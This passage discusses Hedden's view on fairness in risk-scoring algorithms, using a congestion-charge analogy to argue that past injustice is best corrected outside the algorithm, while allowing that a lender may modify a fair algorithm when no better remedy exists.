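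A common threshold also takes existing differences in risk as given, even if past injustice caused them. Hedden suggests correcting such injustice outside the algorithm where possible, and compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. But a lender cannot change taxes or schools, and Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify even a fair algorithm when no better remedy is available.
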